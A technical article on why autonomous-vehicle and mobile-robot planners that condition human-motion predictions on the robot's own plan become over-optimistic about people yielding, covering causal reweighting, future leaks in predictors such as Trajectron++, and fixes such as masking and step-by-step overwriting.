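# Over-Optimistic Robot Plans from Predictions of How People Will React

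## Predicting people's movements from the robot's own plan

A mobile robot that shares space with people has to choose a path while they are choosing theirs. This applies to self-driving cars at junctions and merges, and to wheeled or legged robots in corridors, canteens and streets. The robot therefore needs to predict where everyone will be over the next few seconds. In many current systems, a learned model makes this prediction using the robot's own intended path as one of its inputs, since people react to what a robot does. The software can then test several paths on the model and keep the one with the best predicted result. However, a path may come out best only because the model wrongly predicts that somebody will make room for the robot.

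Suppose a robot car is at a junction without traffic lights, and a human driver is approaching on the road it has to cross. The car can go first or wait for the driver to pass. Going first works if the driver yields by slowing, stopping or changing course. Whether the driver yields depends partly on what the car does, but older planning software did not model this dependence.

### Forecasting first and planning second

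The older software first extrapolates each person's movement from what the person has done so far. A planner then treats the extrapolated tracks as moving obstacles and searches for a path between them. At the junction, the software predicts that the driver will continue at the same speed, so the planner waits. The wait lasts a few seconds on a quiet road, but on a busy one the predicted tracks of the drivers behind keep filling the gap, and the car stays where it is even though a real driver would eventually have let it in.

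In the frozen (or freezing) robot problem, a robot finds no acceptable path because its software assumes that nobody will make room for it. Trautman and Krause (2010) described the problem in *Unfreezing the robot* for robots in crowds, where a planner rejects every forward path once the crowd becomes complex enough.

It would be natural to blame vague forecasts. A simple forecast grows less certain with every step ahead, until the zones where a person might be cover the whole floor, and researchers had tried to cure freezing by sharpening the forecast for each individual. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gave a short argument that sharper forecasts cannot be enough. Write r for the robot's path, h for the paths of the n people nearby, x for the scene so far, and c(r, h) for a cost that counts the length of the robot's path and adds penalties for collisions. The planner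 picks the r with the lowest expected cost:

J(r | x) = ∫ c(r, h) p(h | x) dh

Suppose the forecast is perfect, so that p(h | x) puts all its weight on one set of paths h*. The expected cost reduces to c(r, h*), and the planner has to find a path around n people whose paths are already fixed. As n grows and the floor area stays the same, the cost of the best remaining path rises. Uncertainty about people's paths only makes this worse, because it spreads their predicted positions over more of the floor. The problem arises because r does not appear in p(h | x), so the forecast stays the same whatever the robot does.

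Even in a sparse crowd, a two-stage planner sends the robot all the way round people who walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, although they would have parted to let it by. Trautman, who collected data on 488 runs among lunchtime crowds in a Caltech dining hall, describes one in which the robot hit a wall during such a detour. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reprints the safety counts. The planner that forecast people's movements independently of the robot was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, compared with 19 per cent of 108 runs for a planner that modelled mutual avoidance. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, every planner failed consistently, and human operators with a remote control also found such crowds extremely hard.

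Two-stage planning is still in use. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that assumes pedestrians on straight paths will keep their current velocity for the next four seconds. The planner replans at every step, which corrects forecast errors as they appear, but its main stated limitation is that the robot delays moving forward in dense crowds.

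### Giving the plan to the predictor

Trautman considered two ways of including the robot in the forecast. He favoured a joint distribution, p(r, h | x), in which the robot is one more member of the crowd and everyone adjusts a little to the others. The alternative, p(h | x, r), predicts how people will move given a fixed path for the robot. Trautman rejected it for crowds because, he argued, it assumes that everybody will "give way" and that the robot can fully control the crowd, which makes the robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous".

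The objection is strongest against a model built to assume that people will yield. A model trained on recordings could instead learn that drivers at this sort of junction yield four times in ten, and the danger then depends on whether that rate is accurate. Much of the work on automated driving has used models that learn from recordings.

A robot-conditioned predictor is a learned model that forecasts people's future motion given the scene so far and a candidate plan of the robot. A candidate plan is a future trajectory that the robot is considering and has not yet executed. In symbols the predictor is again p(h | x, r), with r now standing for whichever candidate plan the planner is asking about. It gives a distribution and not a single track, because the same driver might brake or might speed up. The planner uses it in a loop:

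1. The planner proposes candidate plans. At the junction these might be to enter now, to creep forward, or to wait.
2. It queries the predictor once for each plan. After "enter now" most of the predicted futures have the driver braking; after "wait" most have the driver carrying on.
3. It scores each plan against that plan's own predicted futures, with costs for collisions, near misses and lost time, and averages the result.
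4. The car executes the first step of the best plan, usually a fraction of a second.
5. New observations come in and the loop starts again.

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, ran this loop in real time against human drivers in a simulator. Two cars start roughly side by side on a highway and have to swap lanes within 135 metres. Every 0.3 seconds, the planner compares 4,096 sequences of acceleration and steering for the next 1.5 seconds. It draws 16 human responses to each sequence from the predictor and averages their costs. It then keeps the 32 sequences with the lowest average cost and draws 1,024 responses to each. The car carries out the next 0.3 seconds of the best of these sequences. Each cycle simulates nearly 100,000 human responses and takes about a quarter of a second on one graphics card.

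In one trial, when the human driver made no early move, the robot car edged towards the lane divider "expecting the human to yield", and the driver braked. In another, the driver kept accelerating, the forecast changed, and the robot car braked to let the driver past. The predictor had learned from 1,105 trials between pairs of human drivers, so each "robot's plan" in its training data was something a person had chosen to do, rather than a plan that software would carry out regardless. Schmerling and colleagues called the robot "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data". The planner later ran on a full-scale test vehicle, according to *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (2020).

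### From one driver to whole scenes

A year earlier, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had cars plan through people's reactions, using a different model of the human. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, they observed that cars drive defensively when they first predict what people will do and then stay out of the way. They modelled the driver as maximising a reward function, which they estimated by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers aims from behaviour. The planner assumed that the driver would respond to each robot action in the way that maximised this reward, and looked for the action whose response best served the robot. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, with the robot as leader. The resulting car merged in front of a driver to get the driver to slow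 down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares this with a planner that treats the human as only a "moving obstacle" and merges behind the driver.

Schmerling and colleagues objected that this approach plans for a single best response, although a driver may do any of several quite different things. They said such reasoning had already proved dangerous, citing a 2016 collision between a Google test car and a bus.

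*PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) forecast several vehicles together, using the robot's goal instead of its exact path. The model has a separate random variable for each road user's decisions. Software can set the robot's variable while the others stay random, so the robot can influence other drivers but cannot decide for them. In one simulated scene, a waiting car moves off if the robot car's goal lies ahead and stays put if the robot car's goal is to stop. The study did not carry out the plans on a robot. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) forecast pedestrians as well as vehicles. It could also take the robot's planned trajectory as an input, so a planner could compare a set of standard manoeuvres by the predicted responses to each.

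In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo trained a network on 19 million recorded scenes to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They picked a vehicle at random in each scene. In 95 per cent of the samples, they gave the network that vehicle's recorded future and trained it to predict the movements of nearby vehicles. In the other 5 per cent they left that input blank, so the network also learned to forecast without a plan. The difference between the two forecasts measures how much knowing one vehicle's plan changes the forecast for another. When a planner uses such a network, it replaces the recorded future with a plan that nobody has driven.

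### Forms in use in 2025 and 2026

*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a planner from Mercedes-Benz, combines learned networks with a search. One network proposes three trajectories for the car. Another forecasts an occupancy grid for each proposal, a map 100 metres square that gives the probability that some road user will cover each 25-centimetre cell at each moment of the next three seconds. A tree search then tries small changes in acceleration and steering around the proposal. It rates each variant at its worst moment, by the predicted occupancy under the car's outline and by the distance from the proposal. Because the grid was forecast for the original proposal, penalising distance also keeps the search near the path to which the forecast applies.

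Yu and colleagues tested HYPE in simulated traffic that responds to the car, using 200 scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving. HYPE's collision rate was 0.5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for DTPP, an earlier planner that also conditions its forecasts on the car's plan. The difference amounts to about four scenes. PDM-Closed, which relies on hand-written rules, scored slightly higher than HYPE overall.

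Other recent planners use a world model, a learned model that predicts how a whole scene will evolve under a candidate plan, whether as video, positions or internal states. *ProDrive* (Fu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) predicts a series of overhead maps for each candidate. It scores each series for collisions, progress, comfort and time-to-collision (the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion), then selects the candidate with the highest score. The training target for a candidate is the map of the future scene with the car's box redrawn at the proposed position. This redrawing does not move the other road users in response to the car's new position.

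*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) uses a planning objective with an expected cost, averaged over a forecast of people's movements that changes with the trajectory being optimised. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) generates a separate forecast for each trajectory the car could take. *INTERACT* (2026) forecasts traffic for a handful of candidate manoeuvres. Conditioning the forecasts on the manoeuvre clearly helped in lane changes but hardly helped on a general set of hard scenes.

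*NavThinker* (2026) combines a world model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for robots moving among pedestrians. The world model predicts the geometry of the scene and people's paths, given the robot's actions. Those predictions serve as extra inputs to the robot's policy and shape its reward during training, so a wrong prediction that people will yield could affect the behavior the robot learns as well as its choice of path in a single situation. The system has run on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

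### Optimism

All of these planners rank plans by predicted outcomes, so the quality of the ranking depends on how accurate the predictions are for the plans near the top. Optimism is a systematic error in which a plan's predicted outcome is better than its actual outcome. In terms of cost, it is the plan's true expected cost minus its predicted cost, when that difference tends to be positive.

A small prediction error can lead the robot to choose the wrong action, as some invented numbers for the junction show. Waiting carries a penalty of 4 for lost time. Entering now carries a penalty of 1 if the driver yields and 100 if the driver does not, for the crash or emergency stop. The predictor gives a 98 per cent chance that the driver will yield to a car that enters now, but the true chance is 90 per cent.

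| Candidate plan | Cost if the driver yields | Cost if not | Expected cost as predicted (98%) | True expected cost (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now | 1 | 100 | 2.98 | 10.9 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The planner enters when it should have waited. Entering is better than waiting only if the yield probability is above about 97 per cent, so an eight-point error that crosses this threshold reverses the choice, while the same error between 60 and 68 per cent would not change it. If the true figure were instead 98 per cent and the predictor gave 90, the car would wait unnecessarily and lose only about one unit.

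The collision that Schmerling and colleagues cited shows the same mistake on a real street. On 14 February 2016, a Google test car pulled out to get round some sandbags and struck the side of a city bus, as CBS News' *DMV* recounts from the accident report. The car was moving at 2 miles per hour and the bus at 15, and nobody was hurt. Google said the car had predicted that the bus would yield. According to the company's account in Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), the person at the wheel had also expected the bus to yield, and Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put.

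Google's response to the crash suggests that its software had regularly overestimated how likely large vehicles were to yield. Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident* reports that the company changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles "are less likely to yield", which amounts to lowering the yield probability for a whole class of vehicle. The crash alone would not show that the predictions were too optimistic, since a correct forecast of 98 per cent still fails one time in fifty.

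Over-optimism can come from four sources. The predictor may treat a driver's braking as a response to the robot's plan when the driver braked for some other reason. The training data may include few cases in which a car entered and the other driver did not slow down. The planner's objective may let it choose the driver's response as well as the robot's path, as if the robot controlled both. Finally, the search compares many plans and keeps the one with the best score, which favours plans that score too well because the predictor is wrong about them.

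## Why observing a plan differs from carrying it out

A model that predicts people's movements learns from recordings in which every driver was reacting to the others. A driver who pulled out across a busy road had usually seen somebody slow down first. A recording of the crossing is therefore evidence that somebody yielded, but a robot's own decision to cross is not.

Some invented numbers for the junction show how large the error can be. Split the encounter into two steps. At step 1 the approaching driver yields or keeps going, and at step 2 the waiting car proceeds or stays. The approaching driver yields in 40 per cent of encounters. The recorded drivers of the waiting car always proceeded after the other driver yielded, and proceeded 5 per cent of the time otherwise. A thousand recordings then contain these cases:

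| Approaching driver at step 1 | Encounters | Waiting car proceeded at step 2 | Waiting car stayed at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Did not yield | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Total | 1,000 | 430 | 570 |

The waiting car proceeded in 430 recordings, and the approaching driver had yielded in 400 of those, or 93 per cent. A predictor trained to forecast the approaching driver's behaviour from the waiting car's trajectory learns this figure. But suppose a robot drives the waiting car and proceeds at step 2 in all 1,000 encounters, whether or not the approaching driver yields. That driver acts at step 1, before the robot moves, and so still yields in 400 of the 1,000 encounters, or 40 per cent.

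Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 93 per cent comes from the conditional distribution, p(h | x, r), which describes how people moved in the recorded cases where the car in the robot's place followed trajectory r. The 40 per cent comes from the interventional distribution, p(h | x, do(r)), which describes how people would move if the robot followed r regardless of what they did. A planner needs the second figure because the robot will carry out the plan it selects.

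The forecast for staying is also wrong, but it underestimates the chance that the other driver will yield. In all 570 recordings where the waiting car stayed, the other driver had not yielded, so the conditional forecast after "stay" puts that chance at zero. If a robot stayed regardless of what the other driver did, the other driver would still yield 40 per cent of the time. The forecasts therefore make waiting look less promising than it is, as well as making going ahead look safer.

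The error grows when the waiting drivers in the recordings are more careful. Suppose those who were not let in went ahead only 1 per cent of the time. The waiting car then proceeds in 406 recordings, and the chance that the approaching driver yields, given that the waiting car proceeds, rises to 98.5 per cent, although approaching drivers behave as before. With the junction costs used earlier (1 for entering if the driver yields, 100 if not, and 4 for waiting), the predicted cost of entering is about 2.5, so the planner enters, even though the true expected cost is 60.4.

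### The reweighting between the two distributions

The example is one case of a general relation. With the future divided into time steps, let rₜ be the movement at step t of the car in the robot's place, and let hₜ be the movement of everyone else. Let pastₜ be the scene x together with everything both sides did before step t. The relation requires two assumptions. The first is that neither side reacts to what the other does in the same step. The second is that x contains everything that influenced both sides, which is often false in real recordings, for reasons given in the next section.

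The probability of a recorded encounter is then a product over the steps, with one factor for the other people and one for the recorded driver, whose way of choosing is written π:

p(r, h | x) = ∏ p(hₜ | pastₜ) × ∏ π(rₜ | pastₜ)

If a robot follows r regardless, the other people still respond to what has happened so far, so the first product stays. The recorded driver's choices no longer play any part, so the second product drops out:

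p(h | x, do(r)) = ∏ p(hₜ | pastₜ)

Call the dropped product W(r, h). It is the probability that a recorded driver would have followed the plan at every step, given that the others moved as in h. Dividing the probability of the whole encounter by the overall probability of r gives the conditional distribution:

p(h | x, r) = p(h | x, do(r)) × W(r, h) / W̄(r)

Here W̄(r) is the average of W(r, h) over the interventional distribution. The conditional distribution is the interventional one with extra weight on the futures in which recorded drivers would have gone through with the plan. At the junction, W is 1 if the other driver yields and 0.05 if not, and its average is 0.43. Futures in which the other driver yields therefore count 2.33 times as much as they should, and the others about 0.12 times as much, which raises the probability of yielding from 40 to 93 per cent.

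The formula also indicates that assertive plans will look too good. People pull out, merge or cut in mostly when others make room, so the extra weight for these plans falls on futures in which others make room. The two distributions agree when W is the same for every h, that is, when recorded drivers would have followed the plan no matter what anyone else did. A driver who keeps a steady speed on an empty main road comes close to this.

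*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reached the same result for models that learn to imitate an expert. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The correct probability is one half. The paper's formula for conditioning on the choice includes the probability that the expert would have chosen that box, and its formula for intervening is the same without that factor.

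Ortega and colleagues add that the right formula depends on what causes what. If the choice of a box determined where the prize was, conditioning would give the correct answer. At a junction, the order of events rules out some causal directions, since a car's movement at step 2 cannot have caused a driver to brake at step 1. They also show that the two distributions agree once the common cause is visible. If the robot has already seen the other driver slow down, its decision to proceed carries no further information about whether that driver yielded. The error concerns responses that have not yet happened when the planner compares candidate plans.

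### Two causal graphs and a simulated crossing

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) applied the distinction to robot-conditioned predictors. They drew two causal graphs of a robot car and a human-driven car, with one state per car at each time step. An arrow from one state to another means that the first influences the second. In the graph for the recordings, arrows run from each car's state to its own next state and to the other car's next state, because both drivers react. The graph for execution keeps the arrows from the robot to the human but has none leading into the robot's later states, because a robot on a fixed trajectory does not react to anyone.

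The forecasts differ because of the missing arrows. In the graph for the recordings, the human car's position at step 1 is one of the causes of the robot car's position at step 2, so the later position is evidence about the earlier one, much as wet pavement is evidence of earlier rain. The graph for execution has no such arrow, so the robot's position at step 2 is not evidence about the human's position at step 1, although it still affects what the human does at step 3.

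Tang and colleagues then simulated two cars approaching a point where their paths cross. A standard traffic formula, the intelligent driver model, sets the human car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to a target, and the simulation adds random noise every 0.2 seconds. At each step, the car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has the right of way, and the other aims to stop there.

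Both cars start 15 metres from the crossing point, the human car at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. It would get to the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, an eighth of a second before a human car that held its speed.

Tang and colleagues computed the conditional forecast with likelihood weighting, which applies the reweighting formula by simulation. They simulated the human car many times against the robot's fixed trajectory and weighted each run by the probability that a second human driver, in the robot's place, would have followed that trajectory. To find out what happens when the robot carries out the plan, they simulated its trajectory without the weights. The comparison used 10,000 trials.

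In the conditional forecast, the human car always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carries out the plan, the human car sometimes fails to yield, and some runs end in a collision. Even when the human car yields, it starts to brake much later than forecast. Tang and colleagues plotted histograms of the minimum distance between the cars but gave no collision rate. A rate would not carry over to real roads anyway, because the simulated drivers follow one simple formula with noise comparable in size to firm braking. The direction of the error does carry over, because it follows from the reweighting.

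The conditional forecast shows the other car braking early and reliably because the weighting favours the recorded encounters in which that car happened to slow down early. Tang and colleagues describe the forecast as the behaviour of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. This description fits the early braking well, but nobody in the recordings had such knowledge.

### The future leak in Trajectron++

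A predictor trained on recordings that omit nothing important can reproduce this error only if it uses the robot's later positions to predict what people do earlier. This is called a future leak. At the junction, the forecast for step 1 would have to depend on the car proceeding at step 2. A future leak is a property of the predictor's architecture, so engineers can look for it. Tang and colleagues did so in Trajectron++, which can take a robot's planned trajectory as an input.

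Trajectron++ works in two stages. It first draws one of 25 codes, each of which represents a broad kind of behaviour, and a decoder then generates the person's movement step by step in accordance with that code. The robot's trajectory enters the model at three places:

- The decoder receives it one step at a time, which matches the causal graph for execution.
- An encoder that runs only during training receives it as well, which does no harm when the finished model makes predictions.
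- The network that sets the probabilities of the 25 codes receives a summary of the entire trajectory.

The summary of the robot's planned trajectory causes the leak. Salzmann and colleagues produced the summary with a network that reads the trajectory forwards and backwards, which they chose for its strong record at summarising sequences. The model draws the code before it predicts the first step, and the code then affects every step. So the robot's planned position six seconds from now can change where the model predicts another driver will be one second from now. If a plan ends on the far side of a junction, the summary can make the model more likely to draw codes in which others give way, because most recorded cars that ended up there had been let through.

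To measure the leak, Tang and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They divided the robot's positions over the next six seconds into three two-second segments and measured how much each segment improved the forecast of other road users for the first two seconds only. Without a leak, the second and third segments should not improve the forecast, because they come after the period it covers.

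They measured the contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when the model receives that segment, across all combinations of other segments it might already have. To withhold a segment, they replaced it with robot trajectories predicted by a version of Trajectron++ that had no access to the plan. They then repeated the measurements with a masked version of the model, in which the summary no longer reached the network that sets the code probabilities. The values below are for the error in the final predicted position, in metres.

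| Segment of the robot's trajectory | Contribution in the original model | Contribution with the summary masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

In the original model, the two later segments account for about 40 per cent of the total contribution. Their share is nearly as high for the study's two other accuracy measures, but masking removes their contribution.

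The first segment's contribution also halves. Part of that drop may come from removing a leak within the segment, because the robot's position at 1.8 seconds can influence a forecast for 0.2 seconds, and a test with two-second segments cannot separate those two times. The mask may also have removed some legitimate information.

These averages are only one or two centimetres, which would not matter to a planner, but individual cases vary widely, with standard deviations about seven times the average. Most recorded moments involve no negotiation over who goes first, and Tang and colleagues expect the bias to appear only in the few that do. Their evidence shows that a widely used predictor relies on information it should not have. They did not connect the leaking model to a planner and count collisions, so we don't know how often this would change a robot's decision.

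### Why accuracy scores favour the leaking model

Developers normally test a predictor on recordings not used in training. They give it one car's true later trajectory and compare its forecast for the others with what happened. Tang and colleagues did this for three versions of Trajectron++. The distances below are for the best of six forecasts. The likelihood score measures how little probability the model gave to the true trajectory, so lower is better in every column.

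| Version | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot plan | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| Robot plan, with the leak | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| Robot plan, leak masked | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

Masking does not worsen the distance error, and it slightly improves the final error. But the plan improves the likelihood score by 13.4 per cent with the leak and by only 4.8 per cent without it, so a developer who went by likelihood would choose the leaking version.

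Better engineering cannot remove this preference, because the test recordings come from the same kind of driving as the training recordings. In both, a human drove the car in the robot's place and reacted to the other drivers. The true outcomes therefore follow the conditional distribution, and on average no forecast can predict them better than that distribution does.

At the invented junction, each forecaster can be scored on the 430 recordings in which the waiting car proceeded. Its score for each recording is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster that always gives 93 per cent averages 0.25 per recording, while one that always gives 40 per cent, the figure a planner needs, averages 0.89. The forecaster that would keep the robot safe therefore scores more than three times worse.

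Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, provide the cleanest measurement, since they ran one model with and without the leak. MotionLM is a predictor from Waymo that generates the movements of several road users together, half a second at a time. They gave it one road user's recorded trajectory and had it predict another's movements. When the model received that trajectory only up to the current step, its main accuracy score was 3.7 per cent higher than for a forecast that ignored the first road user. When it received the whole trajectory at once, the score was 8.2 per cent higher than for that same forecast, so more than half of the apparent benefit of conditioning came from the leak.

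Seff and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy largely to forecasts that would be "nonsensical if interpreted as predicted reactions to the query agent". In their example, a robot car has stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the car behind moves off, the car in front has nearly always moved off just before. If the planner evaluates driving forward into the space the front car occupies, a leaking predictor forecasts that the front car will move out of the way. The plan looks safe, but the robot would run into the back of the other car.

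Earlier work took the gain in accuracy as a sign of success. Tolstaya and colleagues trained a network on Waymo's recordings, and its average error fell from 3.49 metres to 3.14 metres when it was given the other car's future. They read this improvement of about 10 per cent as clear confirmation that the model was "leveraging future information to improve predictive power". That is accurate, but it would also be true of a network that had learned nothing about reactions. Salzmann and colleagues likewise reported that Trajectron++ had a lower error when given the robot's plan, and described this as expected. Neither comparison shows whether the improvement came from a better model of how people react or from a better guess at what the recorded driver had already seen them do.

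Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026), in *CaFe*, argue that a forecaster may legitimately condition on another road user's future, and that the fault arises only when a simulated driver acts on it. The two positions are compatible once the forecast's purpose is clear. Tolstaya and colleagues also used their network to search recordings for scenes in which one driver affected another, and the conditional distribution is reasonable for that purpose. A planner that ranks candidate plans, however, must predict the effects of its own action.

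### Masking and step-by-step overwriting

One fix is to prevent later positions from influencing earlier forecasts. In Trajectron++, Tang and colleagues did this by removing the summary from the inputs to the code probabilities, while leaving the decoder's step-by-step input in place. In a transformer, a network that computes which parts of its input are relevant to one another, an attention mask has the same effect by making later steps unavailable to earlier ones. MotionLM uses such a mask, as does *CLAW* (2026), a video-generating world model in which each frame can depend on actions up to that moment but not on later ones.

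The other repair needs no special training on robot plans. It starts from a model that forecasts everybody together, including the car in the robot's place, one short step at a time. To test a candidate plan, the software proceeds as follows:

1. The model draws a next movement for every road user, based on what all of them have done so far.
2. The software discards the movement drawn for the robot and writes in the one from the candidate plan.
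3. The model draws the following movements from this altered history, and the software overwrites the robot's again.
4. At the end of the plan, the software keeps the others' movements as one possible response, and it repeats the whole procedure to obtain more.

The probability of getting a set of responses h in this way is the product of the model's one-step forecasts for the other people, ∏ p(hₜ | pastₜ), where the plan supplies the robot's part of the past. This matches the formula for the interventional distribution given above, computed with the model's probabilities. The model's forecast of what the robot's car would do doesn't affect the result, because the software discards it at every step. At the invented junction, 40 per cent of runs contain a yield at step 1. The software then writes "proceed" into every run at step 2, so the share of runs with a yield stays at 40 per cent.

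Exact conditioning would require one more step. Before discarding the robot's movements, the software would have to weight each run by W(r, h), the probability that the model had given to those movements, and this would restore the 93 per cent. *INTERACT*, a planner that forecasts traffic for a handful of candidate manoeuvres, overwrites the robot's movements as described above but applies no such weights. Its text states that the substitution "amounts to exact conditioning". That is incorrect, but the substitution is the better method because exact conditioning would have made the forecasts too optimistic.

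*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* has a similar mismatch. Its central equation equates the distribution conditioned on the robot's whole trajectory with a product of one-step forecasts, each using only the robot's earlier states. That product is the interventional distribution, and it equals the conditional one only where W does not depend on what the others do. When the planner computes the probability of each simulated response, it multiplies the probabilities of the others' movements and leaves out the robot's, which is also correct for an intervention.

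The same paper warns that planners of this type may be too aggressive because they predict that others will yield, and it attributes this to a structure in which the robot acts and the others react. Reweighting is a separate cause of the same problem, and the paper's step-by-step forecasts already avoid reweighting.

The confusion over names goes back to earlier planners. Tang and colleagues note that several of them, including the lane-swapping planner of Schmerling and colleagues, imposed the robot's actions on a step-by-step model to approximate the conditional distribution, which would have taken too much computation to calculate exactly. They instead got the distribution that a planner needs.

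Tolstaya and colleagues had argued against step-by-step models because small errors can compound from one step to the next, the variety of the sampled futures is hard to control, and simulating everyone jointly often takes too much computation. They preferred to forecast the full 15 seconds in a single pass. MotionLM's results weaken the objections about accuracy and computation. In 2023 it ranked first on Waymo's public benchmark for pairs of interacting road users, and 32 simulated futures from each copy of the model were enough to beat the previous leader.

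The length of a step must still be chosen carefully, because nobody can react to anyone else within a step. Seff and colleagues justify a half-second step with the finding that drivers take at least that long to lift their foot off the accelerator after a car ahead brakes. In their tests, the less often road users exchanged information, the more overlaps the model predicted between people who would in reality have avoided each other.

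Removing the future leak does not stop a model from predicting that people will yield. In one of Seff and colleagues' examples, MotionLM forecasts that a pedestrian will cross the road, but once it receives a vehicle's turn step by step, it forecasts that the pedestrian will wait. A pedestrian can see a car begin to turn, so a forecast of what the pedestrian does at a given moment may properly use the turn up to that moment.

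Both repairs yield the model's interventional distribution, which may differ from the real one. The one-step forecasts can be wrong, particularly in situations that recorded drivers avoided, such as pulling out in front of someone who has not slowed down. Masking also cannot remove the effect of causes that are missing from the input. Seff and colleagues therefore claim only that MotionLM respects the order of events, not that it captures causal relationships. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise argues that feeding an action into a world model does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action that nobody took.

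### Predictors of 2025 and 2026

Recent predictors differ in whether they keep the robot's later positions out of forecasts of people's earlier movements. *INTERACT* and the planner with the mislabelled equation avoid this leak because both build on SMART, a predictor that generates all road users' movements step by step. Others use the robot's whole plan from the start. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* encodes the robot's entire future trajectory and combines the result with nearby people's past movements before forecasting any of their future positions. Its stated objective is to learn the posterior distribution of people's trajectories given the robot's, which is the same as the conditional distribution.

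*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), a driving world model, first processes all the points of a candidate plan together. It produces a separate signal for each step and a single pooled signal that represents the overall intention. The pooled signal modifies the model's representation of the present scene, from which the predicted future starts. The end of the plan can therefore influence the first predicted moment, as it can through the summary in Trajectron++. Only a test can show whether it does so in the trained model.

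*RetroMotion* (2025) deliberately lets later points in a forecast inform earlier ones. The model first forecasts each road user separately, then feeds these complete trajectories into a second pass that forecasts pairs jointly. The second pass raises the model's main accuracy score on Waymo's interactive recordings from 0.180 to 0.244. This approach is sound for forecasting what two drivers will do, because both trajectories are guesses about the same future. The model also lets a user give it an instruction by editing one of the separate trajectories. If a planner inserted a robot's plan this way, the second pass would have access to the whole plan when forecasting the other driver's first movements.

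Public benchmarks rarely expose such differences. Tang and colleagues proposed that a benchmark should rank a predictor on accuracy only if the Shapley values of the later segments stay below a small threshold. Three years later, the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) found that benchmarks typically still test forecasts made without any robot plan, so a leak cannot occur in them.

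The most direct recent test comes from traffic simulation. Some simulators accept plain-language instructions, such as telling one car to cut in late ahead of another. The driver behind should brake when the cut-in becomes visible, but in several designs the other simulated cars also receive the instruction, so they brake beforehand and make the cut-in less dangerous. Tung and colleagues ran each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the second run, they deleted the instructions and had the instructed cars replay the same movements. The other road users could see the same things in both runs, so any change in their behaviour had to come from the instructions.

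The test covered four designs built on the same underlying model, using 1,000 scenes. The second column covers moving road users within 30 metres that were given no instructions themselves. It gives the share whose position changed by more than half a metre after eight seconds.

| What a simulated road user can draw on | Affected by the leak | Realism score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's instructions | 82.7% | 0.7651 | 6.06% |
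| Others' planned movements | 26.7% | 0.7628 | 5.82% |
| Others' past movements only | 0.0% | 0.7475 | 10.42% |
| Public forecasts of others (CaFe) | 0.0% | 0.7631 | 4.81% |

The design with the worst leak has the highest realism score, which repeats the pattern from the accuracy tests. In the table, a crude mask that let road users draw only on each other's past movements removed the leak but raised the collision rate to 10 per cent, because they could no longer anticipate each other. CaFe lets them anticipate again by running the model twice at every step. One run includes the private instruction and moves the instructed car. The other leaves out all instructions and forecasts everybody's movements from the motion so far. Other road users learn about a car's future only from this forecast, so they can still anticipate a turn when the car slows and moves across its lane.

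The same idea gives a simple check for a robot-conditioned predictor, using two candidate plans that are identical for the first two seconds. After that, one continues across the junction and the other brakes. Nobody on the road can tell the plans apart during those two seconds, so a predictor without a future leak must return the same forecast for that period under both plans when it uses the same random numbers. If the forecast shows the approaching driver slowing earlier during those two seconds under the plan that continues, the difference comes from the leak. The check requires no record of what people did, so engineers can run it on any plan their own planner proposes, even one that no recorded driver followed.

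## Hidden reasons why people yielded in the recorded data

A predictor can overestimate how often people yield even when no information about the future leaks into its input. Drivers at a junction often pull out because the other driver has waved, made eye contact or slowed very slightly. If the input contains only positions and speeds at coarse intervals, it records one car pulling out and the other braking but misses the signal that came first, so the predictor learns that pulling out makes people brake.

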